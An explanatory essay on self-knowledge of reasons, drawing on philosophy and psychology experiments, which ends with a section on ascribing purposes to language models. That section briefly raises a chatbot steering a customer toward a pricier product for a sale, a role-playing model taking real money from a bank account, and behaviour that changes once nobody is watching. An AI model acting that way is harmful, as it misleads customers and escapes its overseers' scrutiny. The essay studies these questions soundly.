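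Anscombe gives a good account of how Hannah knows what she is doing and what she hopes to achieve by it, but a weaker one of how she knows which of her two grievances led her to do it. Perhaps Hannah knows this directly, just as people know what made them jump. But someone who jumps at a bang usually has only one possible cause to consider, and considers it at once, whereas Hannah has had both grievances for three weeks.

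### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that Hannah has no direct knowledge of her reason. In "How We Know Our Own Minds" (2009), he argues that we are directly aware of what we sense, feel and imagine, but that we know our own beliefs, desires and intentions only by interpretation, using the same ability we use to understand other people. The interpretation is so quick that we don't notice it, so we seem simply to know the result.

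Hannah has much more to interpret than her manager does. She remembers lying awake picturing a particular customer, and how she felt when she heard about the promotion. The words "I can't go on cheating these people" have gone through her head. But on Carruthers's view, those words are further evidence about her reason, not the reason itself, and resentment over the promotion might have produced them.

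People do sometimes interpret themselves this way. Moran describes a man who never thought he had any special feelings for a certain woman. He notices that he is self-conscious near her and feels something like jealousy when he sees her with other people, and he concludes that he must feel something for her. Carruthers claims that we always come to know our attitudes by some process of this kind, even when it doesn't feel like it.

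This would explain how someone can be completely wrong about her reasons without feeling that she is guessing. If Carruthers is right, Hannah's sentence explains her resignation when she has interpreted herself correctly. Her colleagues may sometimes explain it better, for instance if they noticed that she never mentioned the overcharging until someone else got the promotion. Experiments are needed to find out how often people are right about their own reasons.

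However, interpretation seems the wrong model for what Hannah writes about her departure. If she had written "Judging by my recent behaviour, I am going to leave on 30 June", her manager would not have known whether to advertise her job. Carruthers can reply that she may express a decision in her letter without first finding out that she has made it. That seems possible, but then her letter is more than a report of what she has learned about herself.

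### Making up one's mind

Moran points out that someone may say "I don't know what I want" because her desires are buried or because she is still choosing. In the first case she has a *theoretical* question, which she can answer only by discovering something about herself. In the second she has a *deliberative* question, which she answers by making up her mind. We can ask for her reasons for that choice, but it makes no sense to ask for evidence that she has chosen correctly.

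Moran thinks the same is true of belief. He draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by considering the world and not your own mind. Philosophers call this *transparency*. Similarly, if someone asks Hannah whether she believes the company overcharges people, she thinks about the invoices. She can't believe whatever she likes, but her reasoning about the invoices normally settles what she believes. If she had to reach a conclusion and then check whether she believed it, there would be little point in reasoning.

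According to Moran, a mind-reader could know everything about Hannah's beliefs and still lack this authority over them. McGeer (2007), in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, describes his thought experiment about a woman who perceives her own mental states with perfect accuracy but can't affect them by thinking. She would know herself as a telepath might know her. Yet something would be badly wrong with her, because her conclusions would have no influence on what she believed or did.

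Like Dancy, Moran thinks that an agent's reasons are normally facts as she sees them, not her own states of mind. An onlooker can explain a gambler's bet on a horse by his belief that it will win, whether or not the belief is true, but the gambler himself has to ask whether the horse will win. Moran concludes that an agent speaks with authority when she gives the considerations she takes to justify her action, and that doing so presupposes that these considerations determine what she does.

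Suppose Hannah spent Sunday wondering whether to stay, concluded that the overcharging was intolerable, and resigned as a result. The reason that she thinks justified resigning also explains why she resigned, and she can state it without looking for evidence about herself. Now suppose she had instead decided to leave within a minute of hearing about the promotion, and spent Sunday thinking of reasons to leave. She might think of the overcharging and be right that it was an excellent reason to leave, but it would not be why she was leaving.

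Moran accepts that a person's authority may be limited, for instance when she knows that she tends to act against her own judgement. He also accepts that we may be in much the same position as an outside interpreter when we think about our past beliefs. But Hannah may not be able to tell which kind of Sunday she had. And if someone asks her in August why she resigned, she has already made the decision and can only try to remember or work out how she made it.

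### Living up to one's words

Moran thinks that someone who needs training or outside pressure to keep to a decision is to that extent alienated from it. McGeer disagrees. A settled intention to leave involves more than judging that you should. It affects what you say, feel and do for weeks, and it may take some effort to keep up.

McGeer's example is Mr Farebrother, a clergyman in George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. He secretly loves Mary Garth, but has pleaded with her on behalf of a weak young man, Fred Vincy. When Fred goes back to gambling, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin himself, since Mary might then be free. Instead he tells Fred about the temptation, and explains that telling him is the best way to secure his own older and better intention. By telling Fred what he intends, Farebrother makes it harder for himself to do anything else.

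A later paper, *Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015), compares ascribing mental states to playing chess. Chess players can understand one another because they have learned to follow the same rules. If your opponent makes an illegal move, you tell her she has made a mistake rather than try to work out which strange rules would predict it. McGeer thinks that we similarly expect people to think and behave as their stated beliefs and desires require, and that we correct them when they don't. This explains why hypocrisy makes us angry. If we ascribed beliefs only to predict behaviour, we would simply revise our opinion of what the hypocrite believed.

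Suppose Hannah goes to work for a competitor that overcharges people even more. Her old colleagues will call her a hypocrite. She can explain that she didn't know, or apologise, or leave. On McGeer's view, Hannah's authority in speaking about herself consists largely in her ability to bring her words and conduct back into line, so she can sometimes be wrong and still keep that authority.

Hannah may therefore make her sentence true by living up to it. Suppose the promotion was what moved her in May, and in June her manager offers her an equally good post. Before she wrote the letter, she would have accepted. But she has now told everyone that she objects to the overcharging, and has thought about it a good deal, and she turns the post down because of it. The overcharging explains her refusal in June but not her resignation in May, because nothing she does later can change what moved her then.

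The banker Nicholas Bulstrode, another character in *Middlemarch*, is a harder case. He has convinced himself that his wealth and power serve God. He sincerely reasons from this belief to whatever he does, including dishonest business, and acts on his conclusions without hesitation. McGeer uses him as an objection to Moran because he does act on his deliberation, but a need to be important, which he can't see, controls how he deliberates.

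Bulstrode seems to be a problem for McGeer too, because he can keep his words and deeds consistent by finding a pious description for anything he wants to do. Her remedy is that we should learn to see ourselves as we see other people, whose thinking we know is open to influences they don't notice. But then someone has to be able to identify those influences. Peters argues in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading* that shaping minds and reading them go together. This seems right, since Hannah's colleagues could hardly hold her to her letter if they couldn't tell when she was failing to live up to it.

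### Reasons for other people

Hannah had to tell the company when she would leave, but probably not why. *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) summarises a book about why people produce reasons at all. It begins with a double puzzle. If reason is as powerful as many scholars have thought, why did only humans evolve it, and why do we use it so badly?

Their answer, according to Times Higher Education's review of *The Enigma of Reason*, is that reasoning is mainly a social tool. We justify ourselves by giving other people reasons, and we assess the reasons they give us. Philosophy Now's *The Enigma of Reason by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber* quotes them as writing that "Reasons are primarily for social consumption". Their account would explain why people mostly look for reasons that support their own side. This habit helps someone make a case, though it would be a serious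 fault in a tool for finding the truth alone.

Mercier and Sperber also argue that most of our thinking can't involve reasons. If we needed a reason for every step, we would need another reason for thinking that the first reason supported the step, and so on for ever. Lewis Carroll made this point with a story about a tortoise. So we must draw many conclusions without considering why. New Humanist's interview *Why do we use reason to reach nonsensical conclusions* (2017) distinguishes a wide sense of "rationality", which covers any system that draws inferences well, including a fly's, from a narrower sense, which covers only what we can justify by reasons that people recognise as good.

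Hannah's resignation might be rational only in the wide sense. Perhaps she had learned from a year of evasive answers and anxious phone calls that she should get out, without ever treating any of them as a reason. When she then had to write to her manager, she looked for something he would recognise as a good reason. In *The Function of Reason*, Sperber describes a similar pattern in the history of ideas, in which people hit on something by luck and then used reason to defend it.

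Even if Mercier and Sperber are right about the function of giving reasons, Hannah may not have written hers to justify herself, just as we can't infer what a plover wants from the function of its broken-wing display. Her reason could still be true, since someone who expects to have to justify her actions has an incentive to act for reasons she can defend.

When we assess someone's reason, however, we usually ask whether it is a *good* reason. If a company cheats pensioners, that is a good reason to leave it, whether or not it was Hannah's reason. Her manager can check the invoices, but it is much harder for him to check whether they had anything to do with her resignation. So we should expect criticism from other people to do more to make the reasons we give respectable than to make them accurate.

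### Turning habits into reasons

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Cushman (2020) argues that an inaccurate reason can still be worth having. He uses *rationalisation* for a process with the following steps.

1. Someone does something, at least partly from instinct, habit or conformity to a social norm.
2. She then works out which beliefs and desires would have made it a rational thing to do.
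3. Often, she adopts those beliefs and desires as her own.

Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant does not believe that heights are dangerous, but after pulling back it may form that belief, or a desire to avoid heights. It is wrong to suppose that the belief made the infant pull back, but the belief is true and the infant can use it later. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. We inherit instincts that kept our ancestors alive, our habits reflect what has worked for us before, and norms pass on what other people have learned. Rationalisation makes some of this information available to reasoning, which can apply it in new situations.

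Rationalising doesn't always help. Suppose you want biscuits, know that they are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room by mistake. If you then conclude that the biscuits must be in the living room, you have made a second error. Cushman agrees that rationalisation would do more harm than good if everything we did resulted from either sound reasoning or mistakes. He thinks it helps on average because much of our behaviour comes from other processes that usually serve us well.

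This differs from self-interpretation as Carruthers describes it. Cushman thinks that rationalisation is designed to construct new beliefs and desires, not to discover hidden ones. Imagine that Hannah grew up in a family that would never have cheated an old person, and that for months she felt sick whenever she had to phone an older customer. One day she puts the phone down in the middle of a call and writes her resignation, without having concluded anything about the company. When she writes that she is leaving because of the overcharging, she credits herself with reasoning that she never did. But she now has a definite desire not to work for people who cheat their customers. That desire explains why she asks at her next interview how the firm sets its prices, but it doesn't explain why she resigned.

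Critics have objected that Cushman is too optimistic about how often rationalisation gives the right answer. If Hannah had felt sick because of a gas leak in the office, she might have drawn a false conclusion about her employer and acted on it for years. Cushman can accept individual failures like this. A more general difficulty is that an instinct may be out of date. A man who notices how eagerly he eats cake may infer that cake must be good for him, which was much closer to the truth when sugar was scarce.

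In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts that the phenomenon is as well established as Cushman supposes. Other critics suggest that rationalising benefits us mainly by making us more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. Others point out that people often rationalise before they act, as when someone who wants a cigarette decides that one won't hurt. In *The rationale of rationalization* (2020), Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues, including Dennett, broadly accept that rationalisation is a useful fiction, but complain that Cushman leaves it unclear whether beliefs and desires are themselves fictions. He doesn't seem to need the stronger claim that they are. He needs only the claim that Hannah didn't have the desire when she resigned, and the desire is real once she chooses jobs because of it.

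The weakest part of Cushman's argument is his claim about why rationalisation evolved. He shows how it could be useful to turn habits and instincts into beliefs and desires. But Elster's complaint about social scientists applies here, since a hidden benefit doesn't explain a behaviour unless the benefit helped to establish or maintain that behaviour. We can accept that stated reasons sometimes guide later conduct without accepting that people evolved to rationalise for this purpose.

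### Why she left and why she said so

On Monday Hannah resigned and gave a reason for resigning. Giving the reason was a separate action with its own effects. It may start an investigation, embarrass her manager, protect her reputation or make it harder for her to change her mind. She may have intended some of these effects, and people may go on giving reasons partly because of effects they don't notice. So "Why did she leave?" and "Why did she say that?" can have different answers.

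| Why she left | Why she wrote that it was because of the overcharging | Does the overcharging explain her leaving? |
|---|---|---|
| The overcharging | She wants the directors to investigate | Yes |
| The lost promotion | She doesn't want to look bitter | No, and she is lying |
| The lost promotion | She looked for a good reason and sincerely took it to be hers | No, and she is mistaken |
| She felt sick on the phone and acted without thinking | She wants to make sense of what she did | Only if it was what made her feel sick, and even then it wasn't her motivating reason |

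A person's stated reason can be true even if they had an ulterior motive for stating it, as the first row shows. If the manager learns that Hannah mentioned the overcharging in order to get the directors involved, he knows why she wrote the sentence, but it may still be true. He has, however, lost some of his evidence. If Hannah would have written the same thing whatever her reason for resigning, her writing it is very weak evidence of why she resigned.

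He could try the kind of test we applied to the charity donor, removing one of Hannah's possible reasons and seeing what she does. Suppose that on Tuesday he offers her the promotion and she refuses. Her refusal would not prove that she was leaving because of the overcharging, since she has already given him the letter. She may be refusing because she would be ashamed to go back on it, or because writing it made her care more about the customers. He would learn more from what she did before she gave anyone a reason. If she complained about the invoices last autumn, and was already looking for another job when she still expected the promotion, her letter is probably accurate.

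## Experiments on whether people know why they acted

Hannah's manager wants to know whether she would have resigned if she had got the promotion, but he can't go back to May and give it to her. Psychologists can do something close to this by setting up many similar choices, changing one thing that might affect what people choose, and then asking them why they chose as they did.

### Four pairs of stockings

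Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe two studies that they ran in shops, under the guise of a consumer survey. In one of them, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. In the other study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and again chose the right-most one too often. (The researchers found this by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.)

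When the interviewers asked people to explain their choices, nobody mentioned position. Asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they thought the interviewer might be mad.

People also overlook influences when they solve problems. In an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people didn't think of this until Maier, while walking around the room, casually set one of the cords moving. They then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. All of them said that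 the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the more people overhear someone in distress, the less likely any one of them is to help. They asked participants in every way they could think of whether the presence of others had affected them, and the participants kept saying it had not.

People can also claim an influence that wasn't there. Nisbett and Wilson had students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. But 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the emotional impact.

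Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour by asking what would plausibly have caused it, not by looking inward at its causes. They judge what is plausible using theories that they mostly share with everyone around them. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, he may simply believe that people enjoy parties when they like the other guests. He then needs only to check that nobody he strongly dislikes was there. On this view, people will be right when the real cause is a plausible one, and wrong when it seems implausible, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table.

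We can't infer from these studies how often people are wrong about why they acted in ordinary life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that they weren't very good at finding such situations. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, so their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

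### Would an onlooker have said the same?

If people explain themselves by applying shared theories, someone who only hears about the situation should explain the behaviour equally well. Latané and Darley described their experiments to people who had not taken part, and these people also thought that the presence of others would make no difference.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison more precisely. They asked women to read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The versions differed in whether the applicant was very attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. Some readers also expected to meet her. Readers made four judgements about the applicant and then said how each of these five facts had influenced each judgement. Observers who read no application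 guessed how such facts would influence them.

The researchers then worked out the true average effect of each fact by comparing readers who were given it with readers who were not. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and the true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
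|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader likes her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were accurate about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that a good academic record suggests it. But the observers were just as accurate about it (0.98), and they did about as badly as the readers on the other judgements. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, under which a correct report shows that someone is aware of what influenced her only if it is more accurate than one from an outsider who knows the general facts of the case.

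This is a good test, but the experiment applied it poorly. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that several of the studies used inappropriate statistics. They reanalysed the job application data and found clear evidence that readers had access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report.

The correlations in the table are weak evidence in any case, because each compares averages for only five facts. With so few points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and 0.14 and −0.31 are much closer to zero.

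Averages also hide what individuals know about themselves. Suppose the spilled coffee makes Ann like the applicant more and Beth like the applicant less, by the same amount, and both say so. The average effect and the average reported effect are then both zero. An observer who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match both averages, even though Ann and Beth each know how it affected them and the observer doesn't.

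Finally, each reader saw only one version of the application. To say how the coffee had influenced her, she had to work out what she would have thought of an applicant who hadn't spilled any. She could easily get this wrong and still know what she had held against the applicant.

### What the shopper got wrong

Suppose a shopper says she chose the right-hand stockings because they were the sheerest, when all the pairs were identical. Her motivating reason may still have been that this pair was the sheerest, since people can act on considerations that are false, as Othello's case shows.

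She is also wrong if she says that position had no influence on her. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may bring to the task a habit of shopping around, passing over what they see first in favour of what they see later. If so, the last pair may have seemed better to her *because* she came to it last. Its position would help to explain her choice, as Othello's jealousy helps to explain the killing, but it wouldn't be her reason for choosing it. She would have reported her reason correctly while missing a cause.

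But perhaps she couldn't tell the stockings apart, pointed at the last pair because she had to point at something, and thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked her why. In that case she invented her reason. We can't tell from the study which happened, because nobody recorded how each pair struck her before she chose.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs of stockings and chose the one that seemed best, without knowing why it seemed best. This is a good reply to the claim that she doesn't know her own reasons because she doesn't know that position affected her choice. But it doesn't show that her report is correct. If she thought of sheerness only after choosing, she has misdescribed the decision process as well as its causes.

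Ben Newell and David Shanks criticised research of this kind in a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions. They argued that a test of awareness should be sensitive enough to detect what people know, should come soon after the decision, and should ask about the information that guided it. If the shopper's choice depended on which pair she examined last, asking her about the pair's position on the table would not meet the third requirement.

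In their study of word associations, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Students who had memorised this pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cases, memorising the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students almost never mentioned the word pairs, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

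But about half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway. For the other half, "ocean" and "moon" may have brought Tide to mind only because there was a box of it at home. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so participants who cited something else as more important may have been right.

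Another experiment comes closer to showing people inventing a reason. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who spoke with a European accent and was friendly in one interview and cold in the other. Students who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating, although these were much the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said instead that these traits had made them like him less.

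The experiment varied only how friendly he was. It shows that his coldness made the accent grate on participants, but it doesn't rule out that the grating accent then made them like him less. So it doesn't establish that they had cause and effect the wrong way round.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

To show that someone has invented a consideration, we need a case in which she could not have acted on the one she cites. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found such a case in the 1970s. Surgeons had treated their patient P.S. for epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of his brain. His left hemisphere produced his speech and received visual information from his right. His right hemisphere, which could not produce speech, received visual information from his left and controlled his left hand.

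The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left hemisphere and a snowy scene to the right. They then asked P.S. to point to matching pictures from a set in front of him. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The explanation is sensible and he apparently believed it. But the hemisphere that controlled his choice of the shovel had received the image of snow, and the hemisphere that produced his speech had no access to that information. Philosophers and psychologists call this a *confabulation*, meaning a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour that is ill-grounded without the speaker realising it.

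P.S. had an unusual brain, so we need to know whether other people do the same. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a conjuring trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and explained the choice. Each of the 120 participants did this with 15 pairs of faces. In three rounds, the experimenter had hidden a second photograph behind each of the two on view, and slid across the face the participant had rejected.

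Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting those they picked out afterwards, when the experimenters told them about the trick, they detected no more than 26%. They noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. Surprisingly, they didn't notice more often when the two faces looked very different.

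Some of the reasons that participants gave for the swapped faces referred to a feature that only the face in their hand had. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he chose her for her dark hair, which can't have been his reason. Others referred to a feature of the face that the participant had really chosen, such as "because she smiled" from someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Many reasons, such as that she had a nice face, were too general to classify. Raters who didn't know which reasons were which found those for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices.

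Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. When the experimenters described a hypothetical study in which someone swaps the faces, 84% of those who had noticed nothing also said that they would have spotted it, which would be an odd thing to say if they were hiding that they had.

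Another objection is that the test was too weak. Shanks and a colleague had argued in 1994 that we should use the most sensitive test available before we call people unaware of something. Johansson and colleagues agree that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look out for them, but reply that they wanted to study how people choose when they have no reason to be suspicious. This seems fair, since people explaining their choices in everyday life don't usually expect to be tricked.

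The effect also occurs with things other than faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers compare two jams or two teas, then secretly switched them before asking the shoppers to sample their favourite again and explain why they preferred it. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the opposite mistake, in which people confidently rejected the face they wanted when an incorrect movement had led to it. So we seem to tell what we have chosen both from what we ended up with and from how we got it.

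Johansson and colleagues found that people's explanations of their real choices sounded no different from their explanations of choices they had been tricked into thinking they made. They suggest that people may therefore confabulate even when nobody has tricked them. The similarity is a reason to be careful with explanations of real choices, but it doesn't show how many of them, if any, are confabulated.

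Participants holding the wrong photograph falsely believed they had chosen it. If you believe you have just chosen a face for its looks, it is reasonable to work out why by looking at it. Outside the laboratory, the face in front of you normally is the one you chose, and the features you find attractive now are probably the ones that attracted you a few seconds ago. The experiment is good evidence that people often construct a reason when someone asks for one, as Carruthers would expect, but reasons constructed this way may usually be correct.

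### A hundred choices between homes

People do much better when they choose by considering several features of the options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to make 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. The descriptions covered nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, people said how much weight they had given each attribute. In another version, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer for one of their choices.

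The researchers estimated each person's actual weights from the choices. On the standard model, someone gives an option the value

V = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>9</sub>x<sub>9</sub>

and chooses the option with the higher value. Here x<sub>1</sub> might be how large the home is and w<sub>1</sub> how much size matters to this person. If someone keeps accepting a bad kitchen to get a bigger home, her weight for size must be larger than her weight for the kitchen. Only 40% of people fitted this model best. The others took short cuts, such as considering one attribute and ignoring the rest, and the researchers allowed for these. Research in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used the full formula, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

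For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between the reported and estimated weights. It averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies with homes, and 0.57 in the study with films. About half of the people choosing homes had an easier task because they relied on one attribute and only had to name it. Without people who relied on one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate in describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

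The study also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test to each participant individually. Each new observer saw all the choices that one of the original participants had made and tried to estimate the weights behind them. Morris and colleagues paid only the observers for accuracy, but the choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

This was more self-knowledge than specialists expected. Before seeing the results for homes, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and senior faculty predicted only 0.32.

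These results refute the claim that people know no more about their own choices than a well-informed observer does. They don't show that this knowledge is direct, because a chooser may have inferred it from remembered thoughts and feelings that the observer never saw. They also concern what mattered to someone across a hundred choices, so a woman could be right that size usually matters most to her but wrong about why she picked one particular flat. Every attribute on the list was an obvious reason for choosing a home, so the results don't show whether people notice less obvious influences, such as a tendency to favour the home on the right.

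### Missed causes and invented considerations

We can now sort the studies by the kind of mistake they show.

| Study | What people said | Did they invent a consideration they had acted on? |
|---|---|---|
| Stockings | Denied that position mattered | Possibly, if sheerness or the like occurred to them only afterwards |
| Bystanders | Denied that other people's presence mattered | Not shown |
| Word pairs | Cited their experience of the product, not the words they had memorised | Not shown, since the experience may have helped |
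| Two cords | Overlooked a useful hint and credited a useless one | No, they were wrong about where an idea came from |
| *Rabbit, Run* | Credited a passage that made no detectable difference | No, they were wrong about what moved them |
| Cold teacher | Said that his accent made them like him less | Possibly |
| Split-brain patient | Explained the shovel by the chicken shed | Yes |
| Swapped faces | Sometimes cited features that only the rejected face had | Yes, in those cases |
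| Homes and films | Reported which attributes had mattered to them | Mostly not |

In both clear cases of invention, something had separated the choice from the person explaining it. Surgery had done this to P.S., and a conjuring trick did it to the people looking at faces. The second case shows that a healthy person can sincerely give a false reason, and that neither she nor her listener may be able to tell. Most of the studies in the table show only that people overlook causes, so together they don't establish that people usually invent their reasons.

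### When people are likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are often right about why they acted or feel as they do. If a stranger walks up and hits you, for example, you will know why you dislike him. They expected reports to be accurate when the real influence is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible candidates. They also accepted that people can know what they were attending to and whether they were pursuing a particular intention. The studies suggest four more practical conditions.

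The most important factor is probably that the person chose deliberately. Someone who has weighed a home's size against its kitchen has thought about both, but someone who suddenly sees how to tie two cords together may have had no reasons to remember. Morris and colleagues told participants at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, which may partly explain why they did so well. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that such instructions might help.

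Nisbett and Wilson also found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say roughly how they weighed the evidence in their professional judgements. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to rules learned in training and denied that it showed any introspection. That may be true, but if a stockbroker bought shares by following a rule she was taught, she gives her reason when she states the rule, whether she knows it through introspection or remembers it from her training.

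It should also help if the options differ in some way that the person can describe. The stockings were identical, so nothing about them could have been a good reason for preferring one pair. The evidence is mixed, though. People missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. With jams, they noticed more of the swaps when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, but still no more than half. Perhaps people have to be able to put the difference into words while choosing, as they can with two bedrooms rather than three.

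People's reports of why they acted are more reliable if they give them soon afterwards. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration, and a week or two later had them discuss it with a persuasive student who was secretly working for the experimenters. Many changed their minds. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinions, and warned them that the answers would be checked. On average, students who had been in favour of busing remembered having been against it. Someone who can't remember what she used to think is unlikely to remember what she did because of it. But even prompt reports can be wrong, since people in the experiment with swapped faces invented reasons within seconds.

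The last condition is that the person is under little pressure to justify herself. A bystander who failed to help has a strong motive to deny that something as trivial as the number of people in the room influenced him, and Nisbett and Wilson admit that some of their shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. People don't need to justify caring about kitchens. Pressure plausibly has an effect, but none of these experiments isolates it, because the studies in which people had little to justify differ from the others in many more ways.

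Hannah's letter meets some of these conditions. Resigning is very different from staying, and if she spent Sunday thinking it over and wrote to her manager on Monday, her choice was deliberate and her report was prompt. But she was writing to someone who would expect a respectable reason, and she had two plausible reasons to choose from. A friend who had asked her on Sunday evening and would have accepted "I'm not sure" would have better evidence than her manager does.

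## Ascribing purposes to language models

Hannah may be wrong about why she is resigning, but nobody doubts who is resigning. With a language model, it is less clear who is acting. A language model is a very large network of numbers that a company has adjusted until it is good at continuing text, and a chatbot is a language model further trained to answer people. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asks whether such systems converse with us for reasons, as people do. For example, you ask a shop assistant which washing machine to buy because you want to know and think she can tell you.

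Suppose an appliance shop replaces her with a language model and instructs it to play a cheerful assistant called Rosie. A customer asks for advice, and Rosie recommends the £600 machine over the £400 one. Did something here want to help the customer, or to make a bigger sale?

### Which thing would have the purpose?

The purpose could belong to the trained network, which may be advising thousands of other customers at the same time. It could belong to an *instance* of the model, meaning the network together with the text of this conversation. Or it could belong to Rosie, the character.

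Murray Shanahan and colleagues argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that chatbots play characters. They call the network, together with the procedure that draws words from it and the interface, a *simulator*, and the characters *simulacra*. Rosie can appear to want a sale if the simulator convincingly plays someone who wants one. An actor who plays Othello has his own reasons for being on stage, such as his fee. Shanahan and colleagues think that a chatbot has no such reasons behind the characters it plays, and describe it as "role-play all the way down".

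The role-play view explains how one network can play both a cheerful assistant and a pirate. It also gives good reason not to infer that the network is eager to sell washing machines because the character Rosie is. But an actor who kills Desdemona on stage harms no one, while a language model that plays a thief with access to a real bank account can take real money. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role-play affects the world, the distinction between acting for oneself and playing someone who does "starts to look a little moot".

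The character may matter most for predicting what the system will do. Peacocke's puppet walks to the tap because its controller wants it to look thirsty, so it would presumably stop once nobody was watching. If there is nothing behind Rosie's role, no hidden motive can make the system depart from it in this way, and her goals are our best guide to what it will do next. They remain a good guide only while the system keeps playing her, and a few words from the customer might make it stop.

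### The case for beliefs and desires

On the *interpretationist* view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) attributes this summary to Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). The view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it doesn't require a system to have any particular internal structure.

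In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) apply this view to *language agents*, which are programs that connect a language model to files of memories, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues described in 2023. Each resident's program records in ordinary sentences what the resident observes. It then uses the language model to pick out the important memories, draw general conclusions from them and plan the next day.

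One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every other resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little besides the goal unites these conversations. Bennett's unity condition allows us to ascribe a desire in just this kind of case.

A functionalist also seems to have good grounds for ascribing the goal to the agent. The goal in Smallville is a single sentence that the program uses when it makes plans, unlike the separate entries on the tape in Block's machine. If someone deleted that sentence, the invitations and the questions about activities would presumably both stop. The programmers supplied the goal, but as with the robot that guards the sleeper, this doesn't show that the agent lacks it.

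Some theories tie belief and desire to conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so a language agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. On another theory, wanting something to be true is being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that feels nothing would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine someone acting from duty without any pleasure.

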